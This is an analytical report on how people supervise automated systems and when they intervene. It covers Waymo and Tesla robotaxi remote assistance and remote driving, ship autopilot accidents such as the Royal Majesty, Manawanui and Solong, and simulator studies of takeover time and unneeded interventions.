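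Outsiders can't easily judge whether the fix is enough. At a January hearing before California's utilities regulator, a Waymo representative said that stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). In March the company declined to tell the city how long its cars had blocked traffic, how many agents it had per car, or when it would have more capacity. The update also deals specifically with power cuts, and an earthquake or a flood could leave hundreds of cars needing remote help at once for a different reason.

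### The school bus in Austin

On 12 January 2026, just before 8 am, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop signs were extended, so Texas law required drivers to stop. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop.

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, uses video to reconstruct how a Waymo car passed a school bus that was loading students. After three cars had overtaken the bus on its own side of the road, the Waymo car sent a remote agent in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car drove past before the agent answered "No". The Waymo car then drove past the bus, whose stop arms were still out, and the car behind the Waymo followed. Nobody was hurt.

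The car started moving only after it received the agent's wrong answer. The investigators have not explained the mistake. Perhaps the images were unclear, the agent looked too briefly, or the passing traffic made the bus look inactive.

But Waymo's design let one wrong answer override a correct stop. Waymo told Markey that its cars reject unsafe suggestions. This safeguard is easiest to understand when the suggestion is a path, because the sensors can detect whether somebody is standing in it. The question in Austin was about what the scene meant. If no child was in the road, a check for obstacles could have allowed the car to drive on, even though the law and the risk of a child running out both required it to wait.

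A calculation, again with invented numbers, shows why the software shouldn't treat such an answer as final. Suppose it estimates a 90% chance that the signals are active when it sends the question, and agents get one answer in 100 wrong. Out of 1,000 such questions, the signals are active in 900 cases, and agents wrongly answer "No" in 9 of them. The signals are off in the other 100 cases, and agents correctly answer "No" in 99. So 9 of the 108 "No" answers, or one in 12, are wrong. That risk is too high to justify passing a school bus to avoid a short wait. The system could ask a second agent, or keep the car where it is until the sensors no longer detect flashing lights.

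### Earlier and later failures at school buses

Waymo's cars had been passing school buses for months before this, in many cases because of a software fault. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed, traces the fault to a software version dated 20 August 2025 that changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. Waymo had programmed its cars not to get in the way of buses, and after the change, a car that had stopped for a school bus could wrongly calculate that it was holding the bus up and drive on to clear the way.

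Waymo traced 12 traffic citations to this fault, all between 25 September and 14 November, and knew of no collisions. It updated the software in all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. The report doesn't attribute any of these incidents to a wrong answer from an agent.

Austin's school district had counted 23 violations by late January, according to Blad (2026), in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reports that at least four came after the update. The district had asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while school buses were running, but Waymo refused. Talk1370, a local radio station, reports that the NTSB added another case, from 25 March, to its investigation.

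In November 2026 NHTSA began examining whether the update had worked. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the update, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo says it has had no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). If so, either a later change helped or fewer incidents led to a citation.

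The software and the agents share the blame for this record. Waymo corrected a software fault in November 2025, and in January an agent gave the wrong answer to a car that had stopped and sent a question. For most of the later incidents, nobody has yet published a cause. They could come from a remaining software fault, wrong answers or both, and each would need a different remedy. Having cars consult agents more often at school buses would help with a software fault only if the agents were reliable.

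Waymo says its cars handle thousands of encounters with school buses every week and do better than human drivers. The Austin district had reported more than 10,000 violations a year by human drivers, and five human drivers passed the bus on 12 January. But human drivers in Austin meet far more school buses than Waymo's cars do, so the totals don't show who is safer per encounter.

### Tesla's remote-driving crashes

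Tesla's remote staff can also give advice, nudge a car a short distance forwards or backwards and, as a last resort, drive it. Tesla told Markey in a letter that they may take control only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and may not drive it faster than 10 mph. The aim is to move a badly placed car without waiting for an employee or the emergency services to reach it. This ability could have helped Waymo in San Francisco.

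Tesla's operators have crashed at least five times while doing this:

| Date and place | What the car hit | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025, Austin | A metal fence, after mounting the kerb | 8 mph |
| January 2026, Austin | A barricade at a construction site | 9 mph |
| May 2026, Houston | A tree stump | 2 mph |
| August 2026, Dallas | A parked SUV | 0.4 mph |
| August 2026, Austin | A large rubbish container | 1 mph |

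In the first crash, the car would not move forward, and the safety monitor, an employee riding along to watch the automation, asked for help. The remote operator took over, accelerated, turned left and drove into the fence. In the January crash, the monitor had asked for help with navigation. Neither car had passengers, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*.

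According to Tesla's report on the Houston crash, quoted in Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows*, the car had stopped on a dead-end street and, while the operator was getting it out, rolled onto a grassy slope and struck a "hidden tree stump". UA.News' *Five Tesla crashes recorded in the US during remote control*, which summarises a later Electrek article, describes two August crashes in similarly tight spots. The Dallas car was between a concrete mixer and a parked SUV, and the Austin car was in an alley between a utility pole and the container. All three crashes damaged only property.

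These interventions were faulty rather than excessive. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026) says that in four of the five cases, the car had stopped or could not continue before the operator took over. The fifth report gives no reason for the takeover. The stuck cars needed help, and the operators erred in how they drove them, although giving advice or sending an employee might have been better.

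A delayed video feed could have contributed to the two faster crashes. It is a poor explanation for the crash at 1 mph, because a car at that speed moves only about 22 centimetres in half a second. The operator in that crash more likely misjudged the gap or couldn't see all of it. The safeguards Tesla lists for remote driving include limits on speed and acceleration and a check of the connection. The list doesn't include braking for obstacles, though Tesla presents these safeguards only as examples. Waymo's arrangement, in which the car's software makes the final decision on any movement, seems better suited to slow manoeuvres around fences and parked cars.

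The data in *Tesla remote operators keep crashing its 'Robotaxis,' data shows* (Lambert, 2026) leave out every remote takeover that went well, as does NHTSA's list of Avride crashes. Lambert stresses that every takeover in the data ended in a collision, but this doesn't show how often takeovers end that way. Five crashes would be alarming in 20 takeovers and much less so in 20,000, and Tesla doesn't publish the total number of takeovers.

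Motorhead also found that none of the more than 2,700 crash reports from Waymo and Zoox since 2021 describes a person driving remotely. Both companies say they don't do it, so this doesn't show that their staff would drive any better than Tesla's. Two of Tesla's five reports mention the remote operator only in the written description, not in the field for who was driving. All five list the automation as engaged. Anyone who counted crashes from those fields alone would blame the software for a person's mistake. The Tempe crash posed the opposite problem, because the driver grabbed the wheel just before impact.

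### Senator Markey's findings

Markey's office published its conclusions on 31 March 2026 in Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. One concern is the delay between car and agent. The companies gave these figures for a signal travelling one way:

| Company | Typical delay | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100 to 140 milliseconds | 500 milliseconds |
| Waymo, agents in the United States | 150 milliseconds | Not given |
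| Waymo, agents abroad | 250 milliseconds | Not given |
| Nuro | 200 milliseconds | Not given |
| Motional | 300 milliseconds to the agent, 80 back | Not given |
| Zoox | Not given | 333 milliseconds |
| Aurora and Tesla | Not given | Not given |

The report cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, and says that nobody has established a similar limit for remote assistance. It criticises the companies for each setting their own standard. Waymo replied that its agents don't have to react in time to prevent a collision, because the car avoids collisions itself, and Zoox argued much the same.

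For remote assistance, the companies have the stronger case that network delay matters little. Using agents abroad adds a tenth of a second each way to a Waymo exchange that takes several seconds. In San Francisco, the cars waited minutes for a free agent, and a better network would not have fixed that. In Austin, the school bus's stop arms were out when the car sent its question and still out when it drove off, so a slightly delayed picture would also have shown them out. Delay matters most for remote driving, but Tesla, the only one of the companies that does it, gave no figure for its delay.

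The report also criticizes Waymo's staffing. Waymo is the only one of the seven with agents abroad. About half of its agents work in the Philippines, and they must hold a Philippine driving licence, not an American one. Waymo replied that it trains them on local road rules, tests their English, checks their driving records, and leaves complex tasks such as responding to collisions to staff in the United States. Tesla requires its operators to have held a US licence for at least three years.

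Knowledge of American traffic rules could matter when an agent has to suggest a path. It is less obvious that a US licence would have helped in Austin, where the agent had to recognise flashing lights and extended stop arms. Markey's office asks whether that agent held one. The NTSB account doesn't settle this, but the agent was in Michigan, so the mistake isn't evidence against using staff abroad. Tesla's operators had American licences and still hit a fence and a barricade.

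Working conditions also differ. Aurora's specialists work 12-hour shifts, while May Mobility's work under eight hours and take a 10-minute break for every 75 minutes worked. The companies' letters don't show whether these differences affect how often agents make mistakes.

All seven companies refused to disclose how often people intervene, so they can't be compared fairly. Waymo called the figures a trade secret and argued that the raw number of requests isn't very informative, since its cars resolve most of them alone. That is a fair objection to counting requests, but not to reporting how many answers changed what a car did or what share of answers were wrong. Those figures would show whether the agents prevent more harm than they cause.

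Senator Markey's office announced that he would introduce a bill with reporting requirements and standards for delay, agents' locations and their qualifications. The reporting requirements look the most useful. A limit on delay would not have prevented the jams in San Francisco or the wrong answer in Austin, but a record of waiting times and mistaken answers might have revealed both problems earlier.

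## Crewed ships on autopilot: Royal Majesty, Manawanui and Solong

The cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, the New Zealand navy's survey ship *Manawanui* and the container ship *Solong* were all on autopilot, and kept going until they ran aground or hit another ship. The officers of the *Royal Majesty* had about 33 hours to notice that something was wrong, and the master of the *Solong* had about 36 minutes. The crew of the *Manawanui* had only a few minutes, but they saw at once that the ship wasn't turning and tried to turn it.

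### Royal Majesty: 33 hours of estimated positions

The *Royal Majesty* left Bermuda for Boston at midday on 9 June 1995, with 1,509 people on board. At 10:25 pm the next day it ran aground on a shoal 10 nautical miles east of Nantucket Island, about 17 miles west of its planned route. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) traces the navigation error to a cable on the roof of the bridge.

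The cable linked the GPS receiver to its aerial and, judging by the ship's log, came loose about an hour after departure. Without satellite signals, the receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a new position from the last one using the ship's heading and speed, but does not account for the sideways push of wind and current. The wind blew from the east-northeast for most of the voyage. The ship drifted 17 miles in 33 hours, or about half a knot, which is too slow for anyone on board to feel.

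The receiver signalled the switch with a one-second series of chirps, like those of a wristwatch. It also showed "DR" and "SOL" on a display three inches high for the rest of the voyage. The officers all testified that they knew what these symbols meant but had not seen them. The receiver had a connection for a louder external alarm, but nobody had fitted one.

The autopilot followed a planned track, using positions from the GPS receiver. The receiver marked its data as invalid once it lost the satellites, but the autopilot didn't check for that mark. Its designers had expected a GPS receiver without satellites to send blank data, stop sending or repeat one position. This receiver, from another manufacturer, kept sending plausible new positions.

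### Checks that all used the same position

To catch bad GPS positions, the autopilot kept its own estimate by dead reckoning from the ship's compass and speed log, and sounded a loud alarm if the two positions were more than 200 metres apart. While they agreed, it restarted its estimate from the latest GPS position. With the aerial disconnected, the GPS receiver was also calculating its positions from the compass and speed log, so the two always agreed, however far the wind had pushed the ship.

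A second alarm was meant to warn the officers if the ship strayed more than 200 metres from its track. But it relied on the same reported position that the autopilot was keeping on the track.

The officers' own checks had the same flaw. Every hour they marked the ship's GPS position on a chart. The master, who commanded the ship, often came to the bridge and looked at the chart and at a map laid over the radar picture, which also depended on the GPS. The chart and the map agreed, but because both relied on the GPS, their agreement was little evidence that the position was right.

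The ship also carried Loran-C, an independent system that used radio stations on land. The autopilot could take positions from either system but did not compare them. Near Bermuda the two positions normally differed by up to a mile, so an alarm for disagreement between them would have needed a tolerance of perhaps two miles. At a steady drift of half a knot, the alarm would still have sounded within about six hours, more than a day before the grounding.

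The officers treated Loran-C as a backup in case the GPS stopped working. The chief officer testified that he compared the two at 5 pm and 6 pm on the second day and found them about a mile apart. That is hard to reconcile with the other evidence, because the GPS position was probably about 14 miles off by then and Loran-C gave the ship's correct position after the grounding.

### What the officers could see

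Over the last few hours, several signs of trouble didn't depend on the GPS:

| Time on 10 June | Sign | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 6:45 to 7:20 pm | An object on radar where the officers expected the first buoy of the Boston traffic lanes | The chief officer took it for that buoy, though glare on the water kept him from seeing it |
| About 8:30 pm | Lookouts report a yellow light, then several high red lights | The second officer acknowledges the reports but does nothing more |
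| 8:42 pm | A fishing boat radios a cruise ship close to the *Royal Majesty*'s real position | No known reply to the call |
| By 10 pm | The second buoy has not appeared | The second officer tells the master that he has seen it |
| After 10:10 pm | A lookout reports blue and white water dead ahead | The second officer acknowledges the report but does nothing more |
| 10:20 pm | The ship swerves and leans over | The second officer starts steering by hand |

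The object on radar was probably a different buoy, which marks a corner of the shoals and lies 15 miles from the one the chief officer expected. The red lights were probably on Nantucket's radio towers, which ships in the traffic lanes can't normally see. The NTSB excuses the officers' handling of the radio call because it didn't sound urgent and gave a position 17 miles from where the second officer thought he was.

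The master repeatedly asked about the buoys, which was a good check because their positions didn't depend on the GPS. But the second officer based his report of seeing the second buoy on having "checked the GPS and was on track", so the master's one independent check ended up relying on the GPS too.

The depth sounder could also have warned them. Its alarm was normally set to sound when there was less than 3 metres of water under the keel, and in the last hour the ship crossed shoals shallow enough to trigger it at that setting. Investigators found the alarm set to 0 metres, which the crew used in harbour to stop it from sounding constantly.

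The NTSB lists over-reliance first among the probable causes, ahead of poor training, poor design and the second officer's failure to act. It rules out fatigue because the officer had slept for about seven hours after his previous watch and napped for two more before this one. The bridge also had enough people, and both lookouts on duty did their job.

Training is a more serious rival explanation. The second officer had joined the ship six weeks earlier and had three weeks of on-the-job training, with no checklist or exam. Better training could have taught him to compare the GPS with Loran-C. But he already knew what "DR" meant, and he could have questioned the white water ahead without any training on the autopilot.

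For the first 30 hours, the poor display explains the failure about as well as over-reliance does. The officers had lost the GPS signal before, usually for a few minutes, and the jumps in position had usually set off the autopilot's loud alarm, so they had good reason to expect a warning. Over-reliance better explains the last two hours, when the second officer dismissed evidence from outside the system. The autopilot's own manual warned that a navigator might lose interest in "overseeing a faultlessly functioning system".

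### Manawanui: a crew that could not take control

On 5 October 2024, HMNZS *Manawanui* was surveying a reef off the south coast of Upolu, Samoa, with 75 people on board. At about 6:15 pm it was half a nautical mile from the reef and heading towards it at 6 knots (Crisp, 2025, *Final sinking report finds additional causes*). The crew began a routine turn to the right, but the ship kept going straight.

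The *Manawanui* steered with azimuth thrusters, propellers that swivel to push the ship in different directions. *Loss of New Zealand Navy Ship Linked to Training Deficiencies, Autopilot Confusion* (Schuler, 2025) reports that the crew tried to change course with the thruster controls, which had no effect because the autopilot was still on. According to the New Zealand Defence Force's summary, *Details from interim Court of Inquiry report into HMNZS Manawanui incident released* (2024), the crew concluded that the thruster controls had failed. The ship ran onto a reef, caught fire and sank the next day. Everyone on board survived.

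This is mode confusion, a mistaken belief about what the automation is doing or whether it is on. The same control can do different things in different modes, so people who are wrong about the mode will also misread what happens when they use it. On the *Manawanui*, a broken thruster control and an active autopilot would have looked much the same from the bridge, since in either case the ship would carry straight on when the crew moved the controls. The crew could have told the two apart by checking whether the ship was under manual control, but ABC News' *Crew mistakes caused the sinking of a New Zealand navy ship* reports that they didn't.

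At 6 knots, the ship would have taken five minutes to cover half a nautical mile. At 11 knots, it would have taken less than three. It was moving at 11 knots when it hit the reef, according to Newstalk ZB's *Final report into why HMNZS Manawanui hit Samoan reef and sunk*, so it had sped up while the crew were trying to turn it. They probably had between three and five minutes, which was plenty of time to switch off the autopilot but very little to look for a fault in a working thruster.

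The crew in this accident thought they were steering the ship themselves, and they responded as soon as it didn't turn. "Over-reliance" is a poor description of their mistake because they weren't counting on the autopilot to make the turn. It was still a missed intervention, because nobody managed to take control. A camera that checked whether the crew were alert would not have detected a problem.

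Training has more support as an explanation. The inquiry's final report found 12 contributing factors besides the direct causes, and NZDF's *Final Court of Inquiry into HMNZS Manawanui grounding and sinking in Samoa* (2025) lists training first among them. A crew shortage seems unlikely, with 75 people on board.

The design of the controls also matters. When the test driver in Tempe grabbed the wheel, the car's automation switched off automatically. The *Manawanui*'s crew had to switch the autopilot off before they could steer. Controls that take over as soon as someone moves them would have prevented this confusion, but a person who knocked one by accident could switch the autopilot off without realising, leaving nobody steering the ship.

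### Solong: nobody looking ahead

At 9:47 am on 10 March 2025, the *Solong* ran into the tanker *Stena Immaculate*, which was anchored off the Humber estuary in England with over 220,000 barrels of jet fuel on board. The collision caused an explosion and a fire, and killed Mark Pernia, a seaman who was greasing equipment at the *Solong*'s bow.

The autopilot was working properly. Except for a slight deviation at 3:45 am, the ship had held a course of 150° since 1:30 am, according to gCaptain's *Solong and Stena Immaculate Interim Report*. But an autopilot that holds a course doesn't steer around other ships. The master, Vladimir Motin, was responsible for that, and he was alone on the bridge. Pernia was on call as a lookout, but Motin never called him.

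According to Baker (2026) in *MS "Solong" Schiffahrtsgesellschaft mbH & Co KG & Anor v Samskip Multimodal*, the tanker would have appeared on the *Solong*'s radar 36 minutes before the collision, 9.5 nautical miles away and directly on its course. It is less certain how long Motin could have seen the tanker by eye. The UK Marine Accident Investigation Branch (MAIB) put visibility in the area at between 0.25 and 2 nautical miles, which would have given him between one and seven and a half minutes at 16 knots. Motin said he could see for three miles, or about 11 minutes at that speed. Prosecutors put the time at 19 minutes. Even one minute was enough to sound the alarm, and the radar worked in fog.

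Motin told the court that he had seen the tanker and waited until it was a mile away before turning. He said he then tried to switch to manual steering but pressed the wrong button, and that new stickers on the controls had confused him. When the ship didn't turn, he thought the steering had failed, as it recently had on a sister ship. If his account was true, this was the same kind of mode confusion that had occurred on the *Manawanui* five months earlier.

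The judge didn't believe him. In a ruling on the facts in *R v Vladimir Motin*, Baker (2026) pointed out that the autopilot button was above the manual one, and that Motin had used the controls with those stickers for months. After the collision he did almost nothing for a minute, apart from pulling back the throttle when he heard the engine overload. He also said nothing to his crew about a steering problem. Baker concluded that Motin had probably stopped keeping a proper lookout about 10 minutes before the tanker appeared on radar, and did not notice it until impact or just before.

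The *Manawanui*'s trained crew failed to realise that the autopilot was on, so Motin's story isn't absurd in itself. Baker also acknowledged that the expert witnesses were master mariners with no special knowledge of behavioural science. But mode confusion doesn't explain why Motin gave no warning. By his own account, he spent nearly two minutes heading for a tanker in a ship he believed he couldn't steer. He neither slowed down nor sounded the alarm, which is how he would have behaved if he hadn't seen the tanker.

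A jury convicted Motin of gross negligence manslaughter, and Baker sentenced him to six years in prison. Motin would have deserved a longer sentence if his account had been true, because Baker considered it worse to sail knowingly into a tanker without warning anyone than to fail to see it.

### Was the Solong's master over-reliant?

Fatigue, inexperience, a shortage of crew and faulty radar do not explain the *Solong* collision well. Motin had handed over the watch at about 11 pm and returned at 7 am, long enough for a night's sleep, though nobody has established how well he slept. He had been at sea since 1985 and had commanded this ship for about 15 years. The radar was working, and the ship had more crew than its minimum safe manning required, according to The Maritime Executive's *UK Reports Says Neither Ship Had Lookouts Despite Patchy Visibility*, so he was alone by choice.

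"Over-reliance" describes how the Solong's master acted, but it is misleading about what he believed. An experienced master knows that an autopilot doesn't avoid ships, so he can hardly have expected it to. He more likely assumed the sea ahead was empty, even though he knew the route and was approaching an anchorage. The autopilot still made his inattention possible, because without it someone would have had to steer.

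The owners of the *Stena Immaculate* argued in the civil case that the *Solong*'s managers on shore may have known about dangerous practices on board. gCaptain's *UK Court Upholds ‘Virtually Unbreakable’ Liability Shield in Solong-Stena Immaculate Collision* reports that in May 2026 Baker rejected this argument as having no realistic basis and allowed the *Solong*'s owners to limit their liability.

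MAIB (2025) published an interim report in April 2025. Its investigation, which includes watchkeeping, manning and fatigue, was still under way in late May 2026, and no final report seems to have appeared as of early December. The final report could still change what is known about the accident, especially about fatigue, because the court had to decide whether one man was guilty, not explain why a watch like his goes wrong.

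### What a watch alarm can detect

The *Solong* had a bridge watch alarm, which makes the officer press a button at set intervals and sounds throughout the ship if nobody does. Motin had switched it off. The second officer said it had been off since at least December 2024, when he joined the ship, according to The Maritime Executive's *Prosecutors Assert Stena Immaculate Collision was “Entirely Avoidable”* (2026). In his sentencing remarks, Baker said Motin was knowingly breaking the international convention on safety at sea, and called him "a serious accident waiting to happen". But he did not find that the alarm would have prevented the collision.

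That caution seems right. The alarm checks that someone is on the bridge and awake, and both sides at the trial agreed that Motin was on the bridge. The chief engineer and the cook had spent 20 to 30 minutes there with him that morning. He could have pressed the button and gone on talking without looking ahead, much as a 0.2-second glance at the road met the monitor's requirement in the BlueCruise crashes.

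A watch alarm is more useful when the officer may fall asleep. Just after midnight on 6 June 2025, the prawn trawler *Crystal Stream* struck an underwater obstruction in Loch Fyne, Scotland, and the skipper had to beach it. He was alone on watch and "highly likely fatigued", according to MAIB's *Grounding and subsequent loss of the fishing vessel Crystal Stream (LH 147)* (2026). IIMS's *Dangers of lone watchkeeping and fatigue highlighted after loss of prawn trawler* (2026) adds that the watch alarm was not running and was not connected to the autopilot. If it had been connected, it could have switched on whenever the autopilot did, and a tired skipper would not have had to remember it.

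To alert a master who is awake but not looking, the alarm would have to respond to what is ahead. An alarm linked to the radar could sound whenever the ship was on course to hit another. Near a busy anchorage, though, it would often sound for ships the officer already planned to avoid, and officers might silence it, as the *Royal Majesty*'s crew silenced their depth alarm in harbour.

### Counting these accidents, and one that went the other way

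These three accidents can't show how often over-reliance sinks or damages ships. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, MAIB's annual report for 2024 found no sign that collisions and groundings of merchant ships were becoming less common, and described a need to "radically rethink the role of human watchkeepers in the digital age". But that finding doesn't measure how many of the accidents automation contributed to.

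Such a count would depend heavily on how investigators sorted the cases. They could file the *Solong* under poor lookout and the *Manawanui* under training, which would leave only the *Royal Majesty* under automation. Counting every accident with the autopilot on would include all three, but also many in which the autopilot made no difference, since ships spend much of their time at sea on autopilot.

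Accidents in which someone took over from the autopilot and made things worse are harder to find, but one happened on the cruise ship *Crown Princess* off Florida in July 2006. The second officer switched off the automatic steering and took the wheel because the ship was turning faster than expected. According to NTSB's *Heeling Accident on M/V Crown Princess* (2008), the officer then steered incorrectly, first in response to the turn and then to the ship's leaning. The ship leaned about 24 degrees, injuring nearly 300 people.

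The officer closely resembles Bainbridge's out-of-practice operator. The intervention was faulty because the steering caused the harm. It was also unnecessary only if the autopilot would have steadied the ship by itself, and the officer had only seconds to judge that while the ship was already turning too fast.

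## Simulator studies of people supervising autonomous ships from shore

The officers of the *Crown Princess* could feel their ship lean, and the master of the *Solong* heard his engine overload. A supervisor on shore gets neither signal unless a sensor picks it up and transmits it. Researchers have mostly used simulators to study how well people supervise ships from shore, because there are still few autonomous ships to observe.

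### What the operator sees

An operator in a remote operation centre on shore typically has video from the ship's cameras, a chart overlaid with sensor readings, and a joystick or thruster controls. *Towards Efficient Certification of Maritime Remote Operation Centers* (2025) distinguishes three ways to control ships remotely. In strategic control, the operator gives instructions to a whole fleet. In tactical control, they change one ship's route or speed, and the automation carries it out. In direct control, they steer the ship themselves.

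Tactical control resembles the remote assistance that robotaxis get, and direct control is equivalent to remote driving. An operator who feels uneasy about a crossing can slow the ship a little without taking over, which takes less effort than a takeover and gives the operator fewer chances to make a mistake. However, researchers have mostly tested full takeovers.

Lynch points out in *Investigating decision-making in human-machine teams* that operators on shore lose the physical cues they would have on board and depend more on technology. This dependence can undermine the operator's check on the automation. If the cameras and radar don't pick up a small boat, both the automation and its supervisor may miss it. The *Royal Majesty*'s officers had a similar problem with their GPS.

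The data link can also fail. MARIN, a Dutch maritime research institute that studied remote navigation on inland waterways, considers a total loss of connection a critical risk. It says a competent operator must stay in the wheelhouse to regain control in time, unless the vessel can hold a safe position or course by itself.

### More time than in a car, but less than it seems

People supervising ships usually have more time to act than people supervising cars, because ships move slowly and radar can detect other ships miles away. But a large ship may need a mile or more to stop, and it keeps to its old course for a while after the rudder moves. In the last few minutes before a collision, it may therefore be too late for the operator to do anything useful.

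A ship travelling at the *Solong*'s speed will reach an anchored tanker three nautical miles away in about 11 minutes. If the ship needs the last mile to turn clear, the operator's time budget is seven and a half minutes. In a harbour, where the next quay or ferry may be a few hundred metres away, the time budget can be less than a minute.

### How long takeovers take

Shyshova and colleagues (2024) ran some of the first experiments on taking control of highly automated inland vessels. Christensen, Tufte and colleagues (2025) write in *Foundation models on the bridge* that the results suggest takeovers can last more than 20 seconds even in simplified scenarios. That is over seven times the 2.7-second average from car experiments, but the two figures may not measure the same thing. The car average covers only the time until the driver's first action, and a ship's operator may spend much longer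 looking before touching anything.

Twenty seconds is also less alarming on a slow vessel. A barge travelling at 12 km/h covers 67 metres in that time, less than a car at the Xiaomi driver's speed covers in 2.7 seconds. But the barge may be over 100 metres long, and it can't brake like a car.

On larger ships, the best available figures for takeover time come from masters' memories. The master of a merchant ship is often asleep or in an office when the officer on watch calls for help, so to the master, the ship has been running itself. Wróbel, Formela and colleagues used this similarity in *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover* (2025) to estimate how long a takeover might last on an autonomous ship whose crew don't watch it constantly. Their data came from an online questionnaire completed by 47 qualified masters.

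The masters estimated that in an emergency they needed 2.9 minutes on average to reach the bridge and understand the situation well enough to make decisions. They also described two particular calls:

| Call to the bridge | Average time to arrive and understand | Average time available |
|---|---|---|
| Most recent | 3.2 minutes | 10.3 minutes |
| Most stressful | 3.1 minutes | 8.1 minutes |

They responded about equally fast to both, presumably because they couldn't tell how urgent a call was until they arrived. More experienced masters did not report faster times.

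Masters had an average of about five minutes left to act in the most stressful cases, but some said they might need up to 10 minutes to respond to an emergency. Nine of the 47 gave a figure of five minutes, in which a container ship at 18 knots travels 1.5 nautical miles. The survey may also understate the problem, since masters who arrived too late to prevent an accident might be less willing to answer a questionnaire about it.

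An operator on shore would already be at the controls, which should save time. But they would have nobody to tell them what was going on, so they would have to rely on alarms and messages, at least at first. In the most stressful cases, 27 of 37 masters rated the officer's handover as effective, while only 18 rated the alarms and messages from the bridge equipment as effective.

The questionnaire also asked masters for the usual reasons they are called to the bridge. None mentioned fire, but several described a fire when asked about their most stressful call. An engineer who asks seafarers when an autonomous ship should request help could easily get a list of only routine problems.

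### What makes a takeover harder

In *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels*, Veitch, Alsos and colleagues (2024) had 32 participants supervise simulated ships under several conditions. Each participant dealt with two critical events. In the first, the automation detected the problem and handed over control. In the second, the participant had to notice the problem and take over unprompted.

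| Condition | Settings compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Time available | 20 or 60 seconds | Worse performance with 20 seconds |
| Number of ships | One or three | Worse performance with three |
| Software to help the operator decide | Present or absent | Worse performance without it |
| Monitoring before the event | 5 or 30 minutes | An effect on boredom, but little on performance |
| Background | Video gamers or ship navigators | Neither group did better overall |

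The effect of available time is consistent with Shyshova and colleagues' finding that even a simple takeover can last more than 20 seconds. An operator who has only 20 seconds will therefore often be too late.

The experiment varied five conditions with two settings each, which makes 32 combinations, and it had only 32 participants. That is enough to compare supervising one ship with supervising three overall, but too few to establish reliably whether the decision software makes up for the extra ships, which is what a company would most want to know before giving its operators more ships to watch.

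The small effect of monitoring time is only mildly reassuring. In the studies Bainbridge cited, attention began to fail after about half an hour, so the longer test ended just when a decline should start. Operators at work would watch for whole shifts and might go months between emergencies. Participants in a simulator also have good reason to expect a failure, and by the second event they had already seen the automation fail once.

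Given the gamers' results, companies might be able to recruit operators from outside shipping. But two simulated events test only part of a navigator's job. An officer's years at sea might matter more in a storm, or in a dispute over the radio about which ship should give way.

### Counting unneeded takeovers

To measure excessive intervention, researchers need to include encounters that the automation would handle well, as one experiment in a Norwegian ship simulator did. Seven second-year deck officers each supervised an 80-metre container ship in eight encounters based on real traffic in a fjord, for a total of 56 runs. Three experts independently judged whether each encounter needed a person to step in, and four of the eight encounters did.

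At the start of each run, the system alerted the officer to a possible conflict and called them to the bridge. It displayed its planned manoeuvre as a line on a chart, then waited one to two minutes before carrying it out. The officer could let the system proceed or take manual control. The simulator was a ship's bridge rather than a shore control room, but the officer, like a remote operator whom a ship has just called, had not watched the traffic build up.

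The officers made unneeded interventions exactly as often as they made needed ones late or not at all. In one encounter that the system would have handled, five of the seven took over. The officer who intervened most did so in seven of the eight encounters, including all four that needed it and three that didn't, so there were at least seven unneeded interventions out of 28 opportunities. Another officer with the same training and display took over only twice, and so missed at least two of the four failures.

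Some of the unneeded interventions made things worse. In the encounter where five officers took over unnecessarily, two of them steered into a close-quarters situation, in which ships come dangerously near each other. Neither realised it, and in interviews afterwards both thought they had done well. Part of the difficulty may have been that the other ships were harder to predict, because a ferry gave way to a cruise ship when the collision regulations required the cruise ship to give way.

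Several officers said they took over because they wanted to carry out the manoeuvre sooner, so distrust does not explain all the unneeded takeovers. The fastest intervened after 15 seconds. An early turn is often good seamanship because it shows the other ship's crew what you intend to do. The designers had added the wait so officers could catch mistakes, but it led some officers to take over from a system whose plan they may have agreed with. A button for approving the plan immediately would probably have prevented these takeovers.

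Officers who said they understood the system's reasoning did not make better decisions than those who said they didn't. Companies therefore can't assume that operators who feel confident about the automation know when to override it.

Bad plans were also far more common in the experiment than they would be on any ship fit for service. Suppose that one plan in 100 is bad, and that a supervisor judges both good and bad plans correctly three times out of four, which is the best average these results allow. Over 100 alerts, they would make about 25 unneeded interventions and have a 75% chance of catching the one bad plan. That is 33 unneeded interventions for each needed one. Officers would probably intervene less after seeing dozens of good plans in a row, but they would then be more likely to miss the bad one. We can't tell from seven first-time users how often experienced officers would intervene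 or miss bad plans.

### Does distrust lead to more takeovers?

A supervisor who distrusts a ship's automation will plausibly step in too often, but most of the maritime research on this question models or measures trust without counting unneeded takeovers. The wiki page *Trust in Human-Autonomy Teaming* summarises Hynnekleiv and Lützhöft's (2021) overview of trust between people and autonomous systems. They recommend calibrating trust through transparency, training and design, and acknowledge that there are no good guidelines yet for doing so.

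For the thesis *Modeling Perspective on Human-Automation Interaction (HAI)*, Poornikoo built a computer model of how a supervisor's trust in an autonomous ship grows, declines and recovers. The model contains feedback loops in which trust affects the outcome and the outcome then affects trust. Such a loop could sustain distrust, because a supervisor who takes over at every doubt never sees the ship resolve an encounter alone and so has little reason to trust it more. The simulated patterns resemble those researchers have observed in people, but a simulation of trust can't show how often real supervisors take over needlessly.

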